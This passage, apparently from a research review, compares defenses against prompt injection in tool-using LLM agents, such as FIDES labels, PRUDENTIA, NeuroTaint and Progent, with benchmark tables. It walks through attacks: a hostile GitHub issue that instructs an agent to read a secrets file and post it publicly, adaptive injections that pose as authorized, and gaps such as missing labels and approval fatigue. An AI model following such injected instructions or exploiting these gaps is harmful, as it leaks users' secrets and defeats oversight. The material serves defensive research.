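| FIDES, with policies | GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| FIDES, with policies | o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

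Averaged over the four environments, GPT-4o completed 84% of tasks with no defense, 42% with policies alone and 50% with FIDES, so hiding data recovered about a fifth of the completion rate lost to the policies. In the travel environment, hiding data lowered the completion rate. The policies allow many of the travel tools to run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks, so they didn't reduce the basic planner's completion rate, while FIDES had to work through variables that GPT-4o often mishandled.

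OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used the variables better and raised the FIDES average to 61%, 16 points above the basic planner on o1 with policies on. Most of the improvement came because hiding data lowered the score less. With policies off, FIDES scored 24 points below the basic planner on GPT-4o and 6 points below it on o1. Turning the policies on lowered the FIDES score by a further 11 points on GPT-4o and 17 on o1, and better planning can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

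Costa and colleagues found that most of the GPT-4o failures were refusals the policy was meant to produce. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and reading the file taints the context. Other failures were the model's own mistakes. It confused variable names, or tainted the context unnecessarily by fetching a list of Slack channels when the user had already named the channel. The model also succeeded by luck when asked to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. It saw a large amount, judged the transaction suspicious and changed the password without reading the hidden description.

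Constrained outputs might have let the agent complete some of the blocked tasks, but Costa and colleagues left them out of the test because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them. But they classify more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks as data-dependent, so the test gives little evidence about the part of FIDES designed for such tasks.

Another way to recover blocked tasks is to write a more detailed policy, without hiding any data. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tests a policy that allows an action in an untrusted context if the user asked for that kind of action and its target came from the request or another approved source. GPT-4o completed 57.3% of tasks under this policy, compared with 32.2% under the two basic label rules and 79.0% with no defense. The detailed policy needs rules for each kind of choice, and an attack can succeed where a rule is missing. In three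 attacked runs, the agent booked the most expensive hotel in Paris because the policy had no rule for comparing hotels by price or rating.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and the attacks in the test are now too weak to reveal much about current models. Kravchenko and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, with no defense, followed none of AgentDojo's injections in 160 office tasks, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports no successful attacks on two undefended current models, one of them Fable 5, in a small test with 20 banking cases per condition. An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo therefore no longer shows that a defense works, because the model may ignore the benchmark's attacks without it.

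Even with better models, hiding data can still reduce how many tasks an agent completes. Kravchenko and colleagues built two agents from the FIDES features in Microsoft's framework, one that only tracks labels and blocks calls, and one that also hides untrusted data and uses a quarantined LLM. On AgentThreatBench, which has 24 agent security tasks, the version with hiding completed fewer tasks with every model they tried. The share of tasks completed fell from 55.8% to 26.7% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 70.8% to 40.0% with Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 72.5% to 65.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. When they told the models to follow instructions found in data, 5% to 25% of attacks succeeded against the version with hiding. They wrote the policies themselves to compare FIDES with their own system, and they caution that the results apply only to these configurations.

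## Labeling, approvals and testing in deployed agents

Researchers labeled the data and wrote the policies for the AgentDojo tests, but in a product, whoever builds the agent and its tools has to do this. Microsoft released several pieces of software for this work in 2026, all at an early stage.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the FIDES module for Agent Framework on May 20. The module is part of the framework's core Python package, and Microsoft describes it as experimental in both the announcement and the documentation. A developer turns it on with one configuration object, and by default it hides untrusted results in variables.

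The other releases use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to servers that offer tools. GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to code repositories, can now attach labels to its results. It labels files and issues as public and untrusted if they come from a public repository, and as private and trusted if they come from a private one. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, tracks these labels if the user sets a feature flag. It enforces policies for only some of GitHub's tools and doesn't yet support other servers. For servers that send no labels, Microsoft published an open-source gateway that sits between the agent and the server and adds labels and policies. Microsoft describes these releases as prototypes and plans to propose adding labels to the MCP standard.

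### A hostile bug report

Microsoft's example for Agent Framework is an agent that sorts bug reports, which GitHub calls issues. The agent can read an issue, post a public comment, and read or write files in the repository. An attacker files an issue that looks like an ordinary build failure but ends with an instruction to read a file of secret keys and post its contents as a comment. Suppose the developer has turned hiding off and the model obeys:

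| Tool call | Label of the result | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| Read the secrets file | trusted, private | untrusted, private |
| Post a comment | none: the software refuses the call | untrusted, private |

The software blocks the comment because the posting tool accepts only public data and the context is now private. It would also block a file write, because the file-writing tool does not accept an untrusted context. Depending on a setting, the agent either stops or asks a person to approve the call.

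The attacker controls the agent for part of this run. The agent reads the secrets file on the attacker's instructions, and the policy allows this because reading sends nothing out. The rule for posting checks only confidentiality, so a hijacked agent that had read nothing private could still post text the attacker dictated. A developer could also block posting from untrusted contexts, but with hiding off, the agent would then need approval to answer any issue it had read.

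### Who assigns the labels

Each tool's developer normally labels the tool's output. If a label is missing, Agent Framework gives no error message and treats the output as trusted and public, the least restrictive combination. If a web search tool has no label, the context stays trusted even after the agent reads a hostile page, and the agent may write files on the page's instructions. If the file-reading tool has no label, any secret keys in those files count as public and the agent may post them.

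Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabeled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would make forgetting a label safer, but any unlabeled tool would taint the rest of the run, and the agent would ask for more approvals.

Data can also carry the wrong label. GitHub's rule for private repositories, for example, assumes that nobody with write access is hostile and that nobody has pasted in text from outside. Narisetty and colleagues argue that every labeling scheme depends on how labels are first assigned. They expect deployments to fail at this step, which they found under-specified in every system they surveyed.

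Labels that cover too much also cause problems. In AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks change as the agent works, Li and colleagues put their web page injections in advertising banners on otherwise legitimate pages. A single label for the whole page would apply equally to a shop's own login prompt and the advertisement.

### Writing and maintaining policies

To connect a new server to Microsoft's gateway, someone has to do three things for each tool: describe the structure of its results, write a Python function that passes labels from arguments to results, and write a policy or choose a built-in one. When a tool changes, someone has to check all three again.

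Microsoft's policy for sending a message to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program, shows what a realistic rule involves. The policy engine first asks the server who belongs to the channel. It then works through three cases:

1. If the context is trusted, it allows the message.
2. If the context is untrusted but every member may read the contents, it allows the message.
3. Otherwise, it asks the user and lists the people who would gain access.

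Here an action has to satisfy only one of the two basic policies, which gives robust declassification but allows a mistaken release in a trusted context. Requiring both would prevent that but lead to more approvals.

Microsoft also suggests a simpler starting point. MCP tools can carry annotations that, for example, mark a tool as read-only or potentially destructive. A client could always allow read-only tools that stay within a closed system, allow read-only tools that reach the open internet only when their arguments are public, and send destructive calls to the user for approval. This approach doesn't need a policy for each tool, but it depends on accurate annotations.

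### Approval fatigue

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use the term "confirmation fatigue" for the loss of vigilance under constant approval prompts. Existing products rely on such prompts. Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools automatically and asks the user to approve the rest.

For that reason, Kolluri and colleagues think earlier tests were unfair to information-flow control. Those tests counted a task as failed if the policy blocked a necessary call. They compared the results with those of an undefended agent that could do anything, although in practice a person would approve its consequential actions. It would be fairer to compare how often each agent needs a person.

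Let v(τ) be the number of tool calls in a run τ that the policy would refer to a person. Kolluri and colleagues define two measures over n tasks:

- The human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the sum of v(τ) over all completed tasks.
- TCR@k, the task completion rate with at most k approvals, is the share of the n tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k.

TCR@0 therefore measures how often the agent completes tasks without any approvals, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate with unlimited approvals. For an agent without labels, every consequential action counts toward v(τ).

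### PRUDENTIA

The same paper, published in February 2026 by a team mostly at Microsoft, introduces PRUDENTIA, a planner built on FIDES. The FIDES planner receives no information about the policies until a call fails. PRUDENTIA's model is given its own context label and each tool's policy, which is included in the tool's description, so it can look for a sequence of calls that the policies allow. Before revealing a hidden variable, the model is supposed to call a planning tool, justify the step and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

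PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list of ten items, each needing a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can complete all ten items without further approval. When no consequential action will follow, the agent can read the data without asking and let its context become untrusted.

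Endorsement concentrates the risk in one decision. If the user overlooks a hostile item among the ten, the software no longer flags it. Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent for secrets, a blanket permission to treat private data as public, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation.

On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini, the agents completed these shares of tasks without any approval:

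| Agent | TCR@0 (%) |
|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential action | 24.3 |
| Basic with labels and policies | 35.5 |
| FIDES | 50.1 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1 |

The human-in-the-loop (HITL) load was 48.2 for the basic agent, 32.4 with labels added and 18.8 with FIDES. PRUDENTIA reduced the basic agent's load by a factor of 2.9. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA's load was 19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but its completion rate with unlimited approvals was slightly lower, at 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

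Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. They marked posts and issue descriptions as untrusted and the sites' own buttons and text boxes as trusted. Depending on the model, injections diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of GitLab cases and 36.1% to 61.1% of Reddit cases. No injections diverted PRUDENTIA. It needed no approvals, while the basic agent averaged 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every setting, because the injected text never reached its planner.

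The WASP result shows how well hiding can work in favorable conditions. The benchmark's user tasks are posting a comment or upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to read anything hostile. Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES performs similarly on WASP.

No people took part in either test. The researchers assumed that a user would approve every necessary call and stop every malicious one, so the tests measured how many prompts PRUDENTIA removes but not whether people judge the remaining ones better. The HITL load also leaves out failed tasks, in which the agents often kept requesting calls that the policy refused, so a real user would see some prompts that it doesn't count.

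The wording of an approval prompt also matters. Microsoft describes Agent Framework's current approvals as coarse because they don't show the user the full reasoning behind a label. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from, since an attacker can't alter the labels, but they leave the design of such prompts to future work.

### Estimating what influenced the model

Another way to reduce approvals is to taint less data. In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed keeping only the labels of inputs that an analysis finds influential. RTBAS, a 2025 system by Zhong and colleagues, applies a similar idea to tool-using agents. It estimates influence from the model's attention (how strongly it weighs each part of its input) or by using a language model as a judge. According to *PACE* (2026), RTBAS asks the user to confirm a call when this screening cannot establish that the call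 is safe.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, RTBAS reported losing only about 2% of utility, far less than CaMeL or FIDES lost in the tests described earlier. But they classify its check as mixed rather than deterministic, because a language model can take part in it. An estimate of influence can miss something that the join would always include.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which audits the log of a finished run by estimating whether untrusted text influenced a sensitive tool call. It compares the call's arguments with the untrusted text, first by wording and then by meaning, to catch paraphrases. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the untrusted text had been replaced with something neutral. This can reveal that a web page changed the agent's choice of tool even when none of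 the page's words appear in the call. NeuroTaint also stores labels with the agent's long-term memory, so it can trace text that the agent saved in one session and used days later.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, 200 of which contained a real influence. It found 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms. A version of FIDES used as a detector found 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

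That comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage, because FIDES is designed to block calls that might be unsafe rather than to establish what caused them. The FIDES baseline flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks in the test, which may mean that it was badly matched to those frameworks. The memory cases do expose a real gap, though, because labels that exist only while an agent runs are lost when the session ends.

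NeuroTaint's miss rate of 13 in 200 is good for an investigator reviewing logs, but it would be poor for a check that runs before each payment, because an attacker could keep trying until the check missed an injection. NeuroTaint also reports only after the run, too late to stop a payment.

### Attackers who adapt

Attacks tuned to a particular defense broke most of the model-level defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested. Defenses that restrict an agent's actions have been tested less against such attacks. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test in June 2026 on Progent, which instead of labels uses privilege rules that specify which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary software enforces the rules, but a language model writes them from the user's request and may loosen them as the task proceeds.

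The researchers tested the agent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, and repeated the study three times. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an injection aimed at the model that writes the rules. It presented the malicious step as routine and already authorized, and succeeded in 2.6% of attempts.

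Narisetty and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result. The milder wording probably also made the agent less inclined to obey, so the low figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense. In the workspace environment, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so only the banking and Slack results are informative. Protection also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

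Ma and colleagues tested more widely with AutoDojo, in which a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds. The model receives only the success rate of each attempt, with no information about which defense the agent uses. The table gives results for three AgentDojo environments with GPT-4o-mini. ROPE, a defense that Ma and several of the same researchers developed, tracks the source of each sensitive argument and blocks values from untrusted content.

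| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Stock attacks succeeding (%) | Adaptive attacks succeeding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| Progent | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| CaMeL | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROPE | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

Across all five models, at most 1.8% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL. All the successful attacks were in the travel environment, where one of AgentDojo's injections asks only that the agent recommend a hotel in its reply. CaMeL completed between 26% and 53% of tasks, compared with 63% to 90% for undefended agents.

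Rewording an injection is a weak test of labels because they don't depend on wording, though it is an effective test of a detector. An attacker who knows an agent uses labels would look for a mislabeled source, try to mislead the person who approves calls, or use a side channel such as the number of requests. Narisetty and colleagues include all three attacks in their proposed protocol for testing such defenses, but neither they nor Ma and colleagues have carried out those parts.

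### Harder tasks

AgentDyn is a harder test of an agent's usefulness than of its security. Its tasks take 7.1 steps on average and offer the agent 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Each task also requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying.

No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but this is little evidence of security because it also completed none of these tasks. Adding Progent reduced task completion from 53% to 7% with GPT-4o, and from 52% to 25% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions among so many tools, and that its errors accumulated until it blocked nearly everything useful.

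In Li and colleagues' test, MetaSecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions, had the best balance, completing 55% of tasks and following 9% of injections. They suggest that such training may be the more practical defense. However, they used a fixed set of attacks, and an adaptive search had already broken the same model on AgentDojo. They also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which rules out the approvals that information-flow control uses when a policy blocks a call.

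Ma and colleagues later ran ROPE on the same tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 43% of them, compared with 47% without a defense, and 2.9% of adaptive attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 25%, compared with 37% without a defense. These results suggest that CaMeL completed none of the tasks mainly because it fixes its plan in advance, and that an agent can track where its data came from and still change its plan as it works. Some of ROPE's developers ran the test, so independent results would strengthen the evidence.
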